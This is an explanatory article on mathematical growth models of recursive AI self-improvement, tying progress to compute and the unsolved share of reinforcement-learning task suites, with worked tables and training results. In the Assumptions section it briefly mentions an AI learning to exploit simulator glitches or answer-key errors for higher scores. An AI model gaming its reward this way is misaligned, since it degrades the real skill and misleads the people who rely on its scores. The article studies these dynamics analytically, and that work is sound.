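# Growth models of recursive AI self-improvement limited by training environments and task suites

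## What are recursive self-improvement, training environments and task suites?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which gains in an AI system's capability contribute to further gains, with or without human help. People have argued since the 1960s about how fast this process could run, and since at least 1985 some have described it with equations in which the speed of improvement depends on the system's current capability. AI companies now train their systems on very large collections of tasks that software can score. In a small group of more recent models, the speed of improvement also depends on compute, meaning processing power, and on how many of these tasks the system has yet to solve.

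### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity. Such a machine could build a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

The term "recursive self-improvement" came later. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions from nearly thirty publications, including Good's, and finds that most terms in this field were not adopted outside the publication that coined them. "Recursive self-improvement" was, but with several meanings. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, note that everyone uses it for some feedback in which the abilities of AI models help to make better models.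 Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a loop that runs without people.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the last of these meanings, a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company says this has not happened. Recursive self-improvement in the loose sense is well under way there, since its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026, though people still chose most of the research directions. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, has since called the strict sense the "maximalist" version and the loose sense the "prosaic" one.

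The loose sense is more useful for studying growth because it leaves open how the process ends. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adopts it for this purpose and includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, drop "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and instead study "self-sustaining acceleration", which is growth that keeps speeding up while outside inputs such as human labor and compute stay fixed.

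*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes "bounded" self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from the open-ended kind, in which the system also changes the standard. Nearly all the papers concern the bounded kind. Ordinary training on tasks is also bounded, as long as somebody else supplies the tasks and the scoring.

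### One task, eight attempts and a score

Such training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and a training algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. *MCP-Universe RL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case from Salesforce, where the researchers wanted to make gpt-oss-20b, a freely downloadable language model from OpenAI, better at repairing programs.

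Each task starts from a real bug report. The model receives the report and a sealed-off copy of the program from before the bug was fixed. Its only tool is a command line, which it can use to read, search and edit files and to run tests. It works over many turns until it stops. Then the grader runs tests that the model has not seen. The attempt scores 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise.

The model learns little from one attempt, so it makes eight at the same task, each in its own copy of the program so that the edits don't conflict. The algorithm compares the eight scores and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes next, to make the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Over 60 of these training steps, the share of successful attempts rose from about 0.11 to about 0.43, with a peak near 0.6. The average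 attempt grew from 13,000 to 33,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) because the model investigated for longer before changing anything. The success rates were measured on the training tasks, so they don't show how much of the skill would carry over to other tasks.

*SWE-World* (2026), a paper on training similar agents, represents the same kind of task as (R, b, d, U), where R is a code repository, b is the saved version from which the work starts, d is a description of the problem, and U is the tests. The model can learn from the task only through its reward, which is 1 if and only if every required test in U passes with the proposed repair P in place.

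Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI and found that some use "environment" for one sealed container with one task in it, while others use it for a collection of containers. An imitation spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a code repository often holds just one. For the growth models, it is enough to define a training environment as a program in which an AI model attempts a task and receives a score from which it learns. The grader produces the score and can be a set of tests, a written rubric, or another AI model. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for graders with some guarantee of soundness, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, and call the rest "judges". Luo and colleagues needed a judge for their web-research tasks, so a language model compares each answer with a reference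 answer.

### Task suites

A task suite is the whole set of tasks, with their environments and graders, available for training at a given time. The AI company Reflection describes a recent one in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its engineers gathered several million tasks from public code repositories, commercial vendors and their own automated pipelines, and kept nearly one million. The company's model, Beam, made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks of training, an average of roughly 100 per task.

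Many of the discarded tasks were defective, but Reflection also filtered tasks by their difficulty for the model being trained. A task is useful only if Beam sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. The size of a suite therefore depends partly on the model, and different tasks from the same million would be useful for training a weaker or stronger one. Reflection also introduced a harder set of software tasks 83% of the way through the run.

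A benchmark has the same parts as a suite, but developers keep its tasks out of training and use them to measure the result. SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, just as in the Salesforce example. According to Anthropic, models went from scoring in the low single digits to "saturating" this benchmark, or coming close to 100%, in two years. Developers can no longer use a saturated benchmark to distinguish between two good models. A suite that the model has solved has a related but more serious problem, because it no longer provides a training signal.

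Training on tasks becomes recursive when the model's gains feed back into the training. Reflection's run includes modest examples of this. An earlier version of Beam produced the worked examples that the later version started training on, and AI agents built many of the software environments, including the tests. People still decided what to build and what to keep.

### Three uses of compute

Compute is the other input, and a growth model has to distinguish three uses of it. Training compute is used to produce the weights of a finished model. Experiment compute is used for trial runs, in which researchers test an idea and then discard the weights. Inference compute is used to run an existing model, either for customers or as AI agents that do research inside the company.

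Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%. They found no data on the inference compute that companies use in research. A claim that more compute speeds up improvement therefore means little unless we know which kind of compute has grown.

Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to separate from inference, because the model has to run and produce attempts before the algorithm can update any weights. The compute used for this inference counts as training compute. The attempts can be long, with a median of about 12 minutes in Beam's training and about 2% taking over an hour.

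Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. One measure of their quality is therefore the amount of compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This measure is narrow because it covers only how well a model predicts text, but it shows why the growth models include better algorithms and more chips as separate sources of progress.

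### Growth models and four curves

A growth model is an equation that gives how fast a quantity changes based on its current size. Let x be the capability of an AI system, and let dx/dt be the rate at which it grows per year at a given moment. The modeler chooses the formula for dx/dt, and that formula determines how x changes from its starting value onward.

If dx/dt is a constant k, capability x grows **linearly**. It rises by the same amount each year, so x = x₀ + kt, where x₀ is the starting value. This equation has no feedback, meaning a more capable system improves no faster than a less capable one.

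In **exponential** growth, dx/dt = rx, so x grows at a rate proportional to its current level. A system twice as capable improves twice as fast. The solution is x = x₀e^(rt), which has a constant doubling time of (ln 2)/r years.

**Hyperbolic** growth follows dx/dt = rx^p with p above 1, so that doubling x more than doubles the speed. Each doubling now takes less time than the one before, and the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. The curve goes to infinity at the date

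t* = 1 / [(p − 1) r x₀^(p−1)].

Ord illustrates the mechanism with a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of computers, and they run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so speed in the model becomes infinite by the end of year four.

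**Logistic** growth follows the equation dx/dt = rx(1 − x/S), where S is the ceiling. While x is small compared with S, the factor (1 − x/S) is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When x reaches half the ceiling, the factor has fallen to one half and the yearly gain is at its largest, rS/4. After that the gains shrink, and x approaches S without reaching it. The graph of x over time is an S-shaped curve.

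The table shows an example with illustrative numbers that don't come from any source. Every curve starts at 1, with k and r both equal to 0.5 per year, p equal to 2 and S equal to 10.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.55 |
| 1.9 | 1.95 | 2.59 | 20 | 2.23 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 12.2 | infinite since year 2 | 5.75 |
| 10 | 6 | 148 | | 9.43 |

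After one year, the exponential curve is at 1.65 and the logistic curve is at 1.55, a difference too small to detect given any realistic measurement error. After ten years, they differ by a factor of nearly 16. A record of fast growth is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling. Anthropic acknowledges that its own figures may "turn out to be S-curves", though it thinks a stall is unlikely and has not yet seen the curves bend.

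Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach the infinity in the hyperbolic curve; the equation may describe growth well for a while and then stop applying. He also points out that improvement comes in rounds, each of which takes time. If the rounds cannot become shorter than some minimum, growth can outpace every exponential and still never reach infinity by a fixed date. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect various frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape long before that point, but they consider it unknown when these would set in for AI research (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026).

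The shape of a progress curve also depends on the units, so a claim that AI progress is exponential has to specify the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and Ord points out that the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Ord lists limited training data among the things that might stop an AI from improving further. A system could be very intelligent and still lack certain skills because nothing was available to train them on. The logistic equation expresses this idea simply if we read S as the capability at which a system has solved every task in its suite. Few writers have used equations to work out what happens when an AI that improves by solving tasks has few unsolved tasks left.

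## What equations tie self-improvement to compute and unsolved tasks?

The most explicit attempt is a comment on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and its risks. An anonymous commenter posted it during a long argument about robots, apparently in February 2024. A 2023 discussion on the same forum contains an earlier version of the idea without equations, and the two versions overlap so much that the same person probably wrote both. The commenter offered the equations as a first draft, gave no supporting data, and asked for feedback on "any shaky assumptions".

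### The gym and the amplifier

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a researcher known for arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In an interview with the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, which premiered on February 20, 2023, he described AI passing a critical threshold, most obviously the point at which an AI can write the next AI. A LessWrong reader agreed that such an AI would improve itself but thought it would do so only until it reached the next bottleneck. The reader listed three bottlenecks: the available compute, the money or robots the AI could use to affect the world, and the difficulty of the tasks in the "AGI gym".

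AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what people can do. The gym is the collection of tasks on which the AI tests future versions of itself. The reader argued that once the AI has solved these tasks as well as they can be solved, training has no errors left to correct and nothing pushes the AI to become more intelligent.

The reader compared this to an operational amplifier, a circuit whose output is a large multiple of a small input voltage. If an engineer connects the output back to the input so that the two reinforce each other, a tiny voltage makes the output rise, which raises the input and makes the output rise further. The output stops rising near the supply voltage, because the circuit cannot deliver more than its power supply provides. Stronger feedback makes the output rise faster but does not raise this limit. The tasks in the gym limit improvement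 in the same way that the power supply limits the output voltage.

The reader also described what the gym would contain. Software must be able to grade every task, and people must be able to attempt it so there is a human score for comparison. The tasks should be hard enough that the average person scores far below the maximum and even the top 1% fall short of it. Each should have too many variations for a model to memorize. Some of the tasks are to design a better AI for the gym itself. The model proposes a design and gets feedback on how well the design performs, which makes the process recursive.

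The reader expected such a system to pass human level and then plateau as a "low superintelligence", because people wrote the graders and can only devise tests of limited sophistication. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. He accepted that improvement has to flatten out somewhere but saw no reason for it to happen just above human level, since people designed chess and Go and programs can still play both far better than any person. He also pointed out that engineers add harder tasks when a model has solved the old ones, and an AI that can do an engineer's job could do this too. The equations below leave out the possibility of an AI adding tasks, which needs a separate equation.

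By the end, the reader called the three bottlenecks "soft barriers", which an AI could work to raise, but not quickly. Demski thought a few years would be enough, or ten to be quite sure, since a chip factory takes about three years to build.

In this first version, the lowest of the three limits constrains the system. If an AI is short of either compute or tasks, more of the other doesn't improve it. The 2024 equations combine compute and tasks differently.

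### The model of February 2024

The equations appear in the LessWrong discussion *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, where a commenter was arguing with Donald Hobson about whether people could safely use AI for industrial work such as building a fusion reactor. The commenter's plan was to train robots in simulations and give them narrow, repetitive jobs. Hobson thought this could work for a few years, while AI was only moderately intelligent, but would fail once its progress became very steep. He thought they disagreed about whether those few years would be long enough to build the robots. The commenter proposed the equations to estimate the length of that period.

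The commenter explained the relations in words as well, and the symbols here follow that explanation. Capability depends on the quality of the AI's algorithm multiplied by the logarithm of the compute assigned to it:

g = A · log C.

The letter g comes from psychology, where it stands for the general factor behind a person's scores on many mental tests. A is algorithm quality, and C is compute. The commenter justified the logarithm by arguing that a neural network's first answer captures most of the possible gain on a task. With more compute, the network can produce more answers and keep the best, but each extra answer helps less than the one before. This argument concerns inference compute, and Hobson doubted that drawing more samples was an efficient way to use it.

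If capability is proportional to the logarithm of compute, large increases in compute produce only small gains in capability. Suppose compute, C, is a million times some reference amount, so that its base-ten logarithm is 6. Ten times as much compute raises the logarithm to 7, which increases capability by one sixth. The commenter likewise concluded that a tenfold increase in compute would be nowhere near enough for a strong superintelligence.

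The second relation is the recursive one. At any moment, algorithm quality improves at a rate proportional to the AI's current capability, multiplied by a limit that depends on the task suite:

dA/dt ∝ g × (a limit set by S).

In the comment, S is the suite itself, a set of situations inside a "neural sim", which is a neural network that has learned to predict what a physical scene will look like next, so that a robot can practice in it. The commenter's example was Sora, the video generator OpenAI announced on February 15, 2024. A remark about Hobson's skepticism "until 2 days ago" suggests that the comment was written within days of the announcement. Once the AI has solved every situation in the suite, improvement falls to zero because, as in the gym, there is no error left to train on.

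The comment then gives equations for how robots multiply, supply new data and build more chips, so neither the task suite nor compute stays fixed for long. Its model starts when a superintelligence first exists, but the two relations above don't depend on that starting point and can also describe a weaker system that trains on tasks.

Here the rate of improvement depends on the product of compute and the number of unsolved tasks in the suite. As long as some tasks remain unsolved, extra compute speeds up improvement, even when the shortage of tasks is the more serious problem. But extra compute does not add tasks to the suite.

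### A simpler version

The comment leaves the "limit set by S" open. To calculate anything we have to choose a formula for it, and the one below is a simplification and not the commenter's own. Let S be a number, the suite ceiling, which is the capability at which the AI has solved every task in the suite. Let f(C) be any function that gives the effect of compute on capability, with log C as the commenter's choice. Then

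g = A · f(C),

dA/dt = k · g · U,

U = 1 − g/S while g is below S, and U = 0 once g reaches S.

U is the unsolved share of the suite, the part the model can still learn from. The formula U = 1 − g/S is exact when task difficulties are spread evenly between 0 and S, and a system with capability g solves every task easier than g and none that is harder, because the system has then solved a share g/S of the suite. The constant k is the yearly rise in algorithm quality per unit of capability when the whole suite is unsolved.

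If compute stays fixed, so does f(C), and capability changes only because the algorithm does. Multiplying the second equation by f(C) gives

dg/dt = f(C) · dA/dt = k · f(C) · g · U = r · g · (1 − g/S), with r = k · f(C).

This is the logistic equation, whose solution is the S-shaped curve described earlier. The improvement rate r is the rate at which capability would grow if unsolved tasks never ran short. Compute affects r but not S, just as a stronger feedback loop makes the amplifier's voltage rise faster without changing its supply voltage.

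The next table shows four cases with invented numbers. It compares an early system and a late one, each with the original compute, where f(C) is 6, and with ten times as much, where f(C) is 7. In all four cases, k is 0.1 and the ceiling S is 12.

| System | A | f(C) | g | U | Gain in g per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Early, ten times the compute | 0.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 0.71 | 1.74 |
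| Late | 1.9 | 6 | 11.4 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Late, ten times the compute | 1.9 | 7 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |

The extra compute immediately makes both systems more capable, because their existing algorithms now have more compute to use. The early system also improves about 29% faster from then on. The late system passes the ceiling and can now solve every task in the suite, so its algorithm stops improving.

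The last row also shows why U needs a separate rule for systems above the ceiling. Without the rule, U would be about −0.11 and the algorithm would get worse every year, which would imply that practice on easy tasks destroys skill. In this model, S limits what the AI can learn from the suite, but more compute can still raise capability above S.

Other formulas for U would fit the commenter's description equally well. In one, based on the amplifier, U stays at 1 until the AI has solved the last task and then drops to 0. With the numbers from the earlier table of growth curves, capability would then grow exponentially and reach the ceiling of 10 after 4.6 years, when the logistic curve has reached only 5.3. Both curves end at the same level, but the choice of U changes the timing by years.

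### Assumptions

The simplified model measures capability on a single scale, g, which determines both which tasks the AI can solve and how good it is at improving its own algorithm. But an AI could be much better at one than the other. A system that trains mostly on video games might solve nearly all of them and still be poor at AI research. Psychologists use a general factor because people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise together, but AI systems' abilities may be less closely correlated. Demski made a similar point about language models, whose average performance follows smooth curves while their performance on particular tasks can jump suddenly.

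How we average the scores also matters. In a related LessWrong exchange, one participant defined an AI's strength as the harmonic mean of its scores on a growing benchmark. A system that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three tests has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of only 0.25, because the harmonic mean gives low scores much more weight. By the harmonic mean, the system is still far from the ceiling despite having almost finished two of the three tests.

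The equations also assume a single ceiling, S. Real suites mix programming, mathematics, web research and other work, and an AI may run out of useful tasks in one area while it can still learn from another. Task difficulties may be unevenly spread too. If half the tasks are easier than a tenth of S, the AI has solved half the suite by the time its capability reaches that level, and the formula for U greatly overstates how much is left.

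U counts every unsolved task equally, regardless of difficulty, so in the equation a task contributes fully to learning until the model solves it and then contributes nothing. This assumption is doubtful for very weak models. Their U is close to 1, but they may fail nearly all the tasks on every attempt and learn almost nothing from them, which is why Reflection filtered Beam's tasks by difficulty.

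We also have to assume that a higher score from the grader always means a more capable system. The commenter knew this could fail. Some exam answer keys contain errors, and an AI that learns to exploit glitches in a simulator gets worse at the real task, so its rate of improvement could become negative. The simplified version leaves this case out because its U cannot fall below zero.

The remaining assumption, which is easier to miss, is that the AI can turn unsolved tasks into a better algorithm as long as any remain. Another participant in the related exchange gave the counterexample of a simple evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to candidate solutions and keeps the best. If it can adjust its own settings, such as how many changes it makes in each round, and has a test suite to measure the results, it does improve itself. But it will never invent the gradient-based methods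 that train modern neural networks, so it gets stuck while most of the suite is still unsolved. Adding tasks would not help, because the limit comes from the algorithm itself.

The logistic equation also has no equivalent of Yudkowsky's critical threshold, because even the weakest AI improves itself at close to the full rate r. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement*, another informal model from LessWrong, does have one. It also uses an S-curve, but it plots the intelligence that comes out against the intelligence that goes into building a better AI, rather than against time. At the low end, the AIs are too weak to help much. In the middle, each extra unit of intelligence put in yields more than one unit of extra performance, and at the high end, further improvements are hard to find. The full model has a series of overlapping curves, one for each category of improvement, so progress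 could slow in one category while it speeds up in another.

The logistic equation also leaves out human researchers, who currently do much of the work of improving AI systems and could improve a weak AI until it crosses such a threshold. A more complete model would need a separate term for their work.

### Hobson's objection

Hobson was replying specifically to the commenter's claim that robots learn from real-world practice along a logarithmic curve, which the commenter had admitted "comes from intuition". His main complaint about the method was that the commenter seemed to be "eyeballing and curve fitting". He thought the curves should follow from a broader model of the world.

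The intuition was that a robot makes many mistakes when it first tries a new task and learns quickly from them. The remaining mistakes are rarer, and each takes longer to find. In the commenter's medical example, doctors soon discover if a treatment kills patients immediately, but they have to wait ten years to discover that it kills them ten years later.

Hobson answered with his own medical example. Suppose a medical robot makes some mistakes that kill patients at once and others that damage their DNA and cause cancer years later. It quickly stops making the first kind but learns about the second only as patients die. Then it gets a gene sequencer and can detect DNA damage right away. Its learning suddenly speeds up, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from its earlier progress.

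Hobson had asked for a derivation, but the commenter appealed to experience instead, arguing that robots do learn this way. A robot fails at a task, engineers train it on the failure, and the process repeats. The commenter said the results match real-world experience very well.

In a simple case, the number of flaws found grows logarithmically with the number of attempts. Suppose a robot has ten flaws that each show up about once in 10 attempts, ten that show up about once in 100, ten that show up about once in 1,000, and so on. After 100 attempts it will have run into most of the first 20 flaws, and after 1,000 attempts most of the first 30. Each further ten flaws take ten times as many attempts. But this result depends on each group having the same number of flaws. If rare flaws are more numerous than common ones, the number found rises faster than a logarithm, and if they are less numerous,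 it rises more slowly. Hobson's gene sequencer makes a whole group of slow discoveries fast.

The same objection applies to the formula U = 1 − g/S, which is exact only if task difficulties are evenly spread. It matters less for the claim that improvement stops when the AI can learn nothing more from the suite, since that holds for any U that falls to zero. But the objection does affect the dates, which depend on the shape of every curve in the model, and the commenter introduced the equations to get a timeline.

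## Why does a solved task stop improving the model?

The simplified growth model assumes that an AI stops learning from tasks once it can solve them. In reinforcement learning for language models, this follows from how the training algorithm turns scores into changes to the model. The same arithmetic also gives a better formula for U that excludes tasks far beyond the model's ability.

### Learning from differences between attempts

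Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from 2024. It compares n attempts at the same task, as in the Salesforce example, by giving each one an "advantage", a number that determines how much more or less likely training makes that attempt:

advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean of the n scores) / (standard deviation of the n scores),

where rᵢ is the score of attempt i. Suppose two of eight attempts pass and score 1, while the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight attempts pass, every score equals the mean. All eight advantages are then zero, and the task doesn't change the model at all. The same happens if all eight fail.

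Other algorithms compare each score with a predicted score instead of with the scores of other attempts. A solved task also stops improving the model under these algorithms once the prediction is accurate, because the score matches the prediction and leaves no error to correct.

We can calculate how often a task gives a useful group. Let p be the chance that one attempt passes, and assume that the attempts are independent. All n attempts pass with probability p^n, and all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case the scores differ, so the chance that a group is informative is

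1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n.

If a model makes eight attempts and each passes with probability p = 0.5, the probability of getting both passes and failures is 1 − 1/256 − 1/256, or about 0.99. At p = 0.99 it is about 0.08, because all eight attempts pass 92% of the time. The formula is symmetric, so it also gives about 0.08 at p = 0.01.

| Chance that one attempt passes | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
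|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.999 or 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.06 |

No sharp line separates solved tasks from unsolved ones. A model that passes a task 99% of the time can still learn from about one in 13 groups of eight attempts. Larger groups make more tasks informative but use more compute. At p = 0.01, the model needs roughly 100 attempts for each informative group, in groups of either 8 or 16. At p = 0.5, it needs about eight attempts with groups of eight. Extra compute can therefore extract a signal from harder tasks, so U depends partly on compute, although the simplified growth model treats them as separate factors.

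The formula also assumes that the grader only passes or fails each attempt. If the grader gives partial credit, eight failed attempts can still have different scores, and the model can learn from the better ones.

### How U should change

A version of U that matches GRPO would average the chance of an informative group over the whole suite:

U = average over all tasks of [1 − pᵢ^n − (1 − pᵢ)^n],

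where pᵢ is the model's chance of passing task i.

The effect on growth depends on how p changes with the system's capability, g. For illustration, suppose p = 1 / (1 + e^((d − g)/w)), where d is the difficulty of the task and w determines how gradually success falls off as tasks get harder. The system passes half the time when d equals g. If difficulties are evenly spread between 0 and S, as before, tasks far below or far above g add almost nothing to U, so U comes almost entirely from a band of tasks around g. With eight attempts per group, the effective width of the band is 2w(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/7), or about 5.2w, so U is about 5.2w/S as long as the whole band lies within the suite.

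The next table compares this version with the earlier formula for S = 12 and w = 0.5.

| Capability g | U = 1 − g/S | U as a band |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 11 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 0 | 0.03 |

The important difference is in shape, since a larger k would make up for the lower values in the last column. The original U falls from the beginning, while the band version stays flat until the system approaches the hardest tasks and then drops quickly. With the band version, capability would grow almost exponentially for longer and then level off more abruptly, so the ceiling would be harder to predict from past growth. The system could also learn a little beyond S, because it would still sometimes fail the hardest tasks.

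The band version can also stall in ways that the logistic equation cannot. If a suite has no easy tasks, a weak system fails everything and never starts to improve, so growth requires a minimum starting ability. A wide gap in difficulty can stop a stronger system in the same way, even if the suite has thousands of harder tasks beyond the gap.

### Keeping the tasks informative

*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and two universities, describes the loss of signal in practice. The researchers trained the language model Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. As training went on, the model solved a growing share of the problems on all 16 attempts. Fewer problems in each batch then contributed to the update, so the updates became smaller and noisier.

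Their remedy, dynamic sampling, discards every group in which all attempts passed or all failed, and keeps drawing new problems until the batch is full of mixed groups. Plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Four other changes brought the score to 42%, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%. This was the largest single gain, though its size may depend on the order in which the researchers added the changes.

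Dynamic sampling finds informative groups but doesn't create them. If only a tenth of the groups are informative, the model has to attempt about ten times as many problems to fill a batch. Each update remains useful, but progress per attempt falls in proportion to U. According to *DAPO*, this need not slow training, because the longest attempts in each batch usually take up most of the time. However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found in a test with eight attempts per problem that dynamic sampling improved the quantity the algorithm optimizes but not the model's accuracy, and that each step required more computation.

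Predicting which tasks will be uninformative and skipping them saves compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, permanently removed a problem once the model passed it at least 90% of the time, because easy problems tend to stay easy. With this rule, the model's pass rate leveled off at a higher value than without it.

These filters don't help with tasks that the model always fails. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that dynamic sampling makes the same number of attempts at every task, so it discards most of the hardest ones and concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. The paper's own method makes more attempts at tasks that need them to produce a signal. *CoScale-RL* (2026) first labels every problem unsolvable and gathers more example solutions for the ones the model cannot solve. Once the model sometimes solves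 a problem, the method makes more attempts at it.

Hints can have the same effect. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on puzzles and games shown as images. When the environment added a text description of the key facts in the image, the average success rate on single-turn tasks rose from 13.5% to 31.7%. They started training with such help and withdrew it as the model improved, while gradually making the puzzles larger. Together, these changes raised the smaller model's score on unfamiliar multi-turn environments from 12.2 to 16.8. In the growth model, all these methods bring hard tasks into the band sooner, but they don't add harder tasks at the top of the suite.

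Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, adjust the difficulty of the tasks themselves. They used a language model to turn programming-contest problems into 2,739 environments, each of which can generate any number of exercises with a known answer. The difficulty depends on the size of the input, such as the length of a list or the number of connections in a network. After each training step, a controller updates it:

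new difficulty = d + β(a − τ),

where d is the current difficulty, a is the share of attempts that passed, τ is the target share and β is the step size. If the target is 0.5 and the model passes six of eight attempts, the difficulty rises by a quarter of β. If it passes only two, the difficulty falls by the same amount.

Training uses 64 environments at a time. The system replaces an environment when its difficulty has stopped rising over the last ten steps, when the model has failed everything in it for five steps, or when it has stayed at its maximum difficulty for five steps. Replaced environments go back into the pool because a stronger model may learn from them later.

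Xu and colleagues compared training in adaptive environments with training on two fixed sets of mathematics problems. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on five benchmarks rose from 35.91 to 54.25 with adaptive environments, to 52.04 with a fixed set of 7,500 problems, and to 51.08 with a fixed set of 103,000. The adaptive run had a higher share of informative groups and kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, while the other two leveled off earlier. Its advantage of about two points over the smaller fixed set is modest, but the larger fixed set did no better than the smaller one, so the number of problems alone cannot explain the result.

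The controller delays the point at which an environment stops improving the model, but does not eliminate it. Each environment has a maximum difficulty, because very large inputs do not fit in the model's prompt or take too long to check. Lengthening a list also does not change the kind of exercise, and Xu and colleagues expect learning to plateau once a model has mastered the pattern.

### Do training curves flatten?

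If solved tasks lose their signal, a model that trains on a fixed suite for long enough should improve more and more slowly. Khatri and colleagues provide the largest public test. They took a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, held out 1,000 of them, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the rest. More compute meant more passes through the same problems. Every 100 steps, they measured the pass rate on the held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each, and they fitted the results with

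R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R is the pass rate after an amount C of training compute, R₀ is the starting rate, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), including a single run of 100,000. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of that run, and it closely predicted the second half. It put the ceiling at 0.645, and the model leveled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual formula for the first stage of training a language model, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. When the researchers left out more of the early data, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the first curve's ceiling stayed at 0.645.

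This formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute. If x is the share of the possible gain the model has achieved, then dx/d(ln C) = B·x(1 − x). B was 1.77 and 2.01 for two of the training methods in the study. With B = 2, the model makes half of the possible gain by C_mid, 80% by twice that amount, 94% by four times and 99% by ten times. The last few percent therefore take most of the compute. The gap to the ceiling shrinks as a power of compute, which is slower than the exponential decay of the gap in the logistic growth model.

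R_max doesn't directly measure the suite ceiling S, which in the growth model depends only on the tasks. Khatri and colleagues raised R_max from 0.52 to 0.61 without changing the problems, by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Larger batches, longer answers and a bigger model also raised it.

When the model leveled off, it was also still failing more than a third of its attempts at the held-out problems. The band version of U allows for this, since the remaining problems may have been too hard to give a signal. The model could also have memorized its training problems or been too small. The best evidence that uninformative tasks contributed is that the ceiling rose when the researchers filtered out problems the model had nearly mastered, and also when they left groups with identical scores out of the calculation. They didn't vary the number of problems, so we don't know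 how much a larger suite would have helped.

A plateau can be hard to predict from early results. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of each run, the one with a ceiling and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both formulas fitted almost perfectly. When the researchers continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics run followed the straight line more closely, while the mixed run flattened.

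The run with more tasks flattened first. A model with a single suite ceiling wouldn't predict this, but two runs are too few to establish a pattern. Cheng and colleagues also proved that, over a limited range, both formulas approximate their own theoretical model of training. A good fit to either formula over such a range is therefore weak evidence about where training ends.

Their results suggest that a task can also stop improving the model because the model almost never solves it. On mathematics benchmarks, training usually raised the models' pass rate on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems they solved within 1,024 attempts. For some hard problems, p had apparently fallen toward zero, so the model would be less likely to learn from them if they were in the suite. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, training the Qwen model on mathematics raised the share of problems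 it solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

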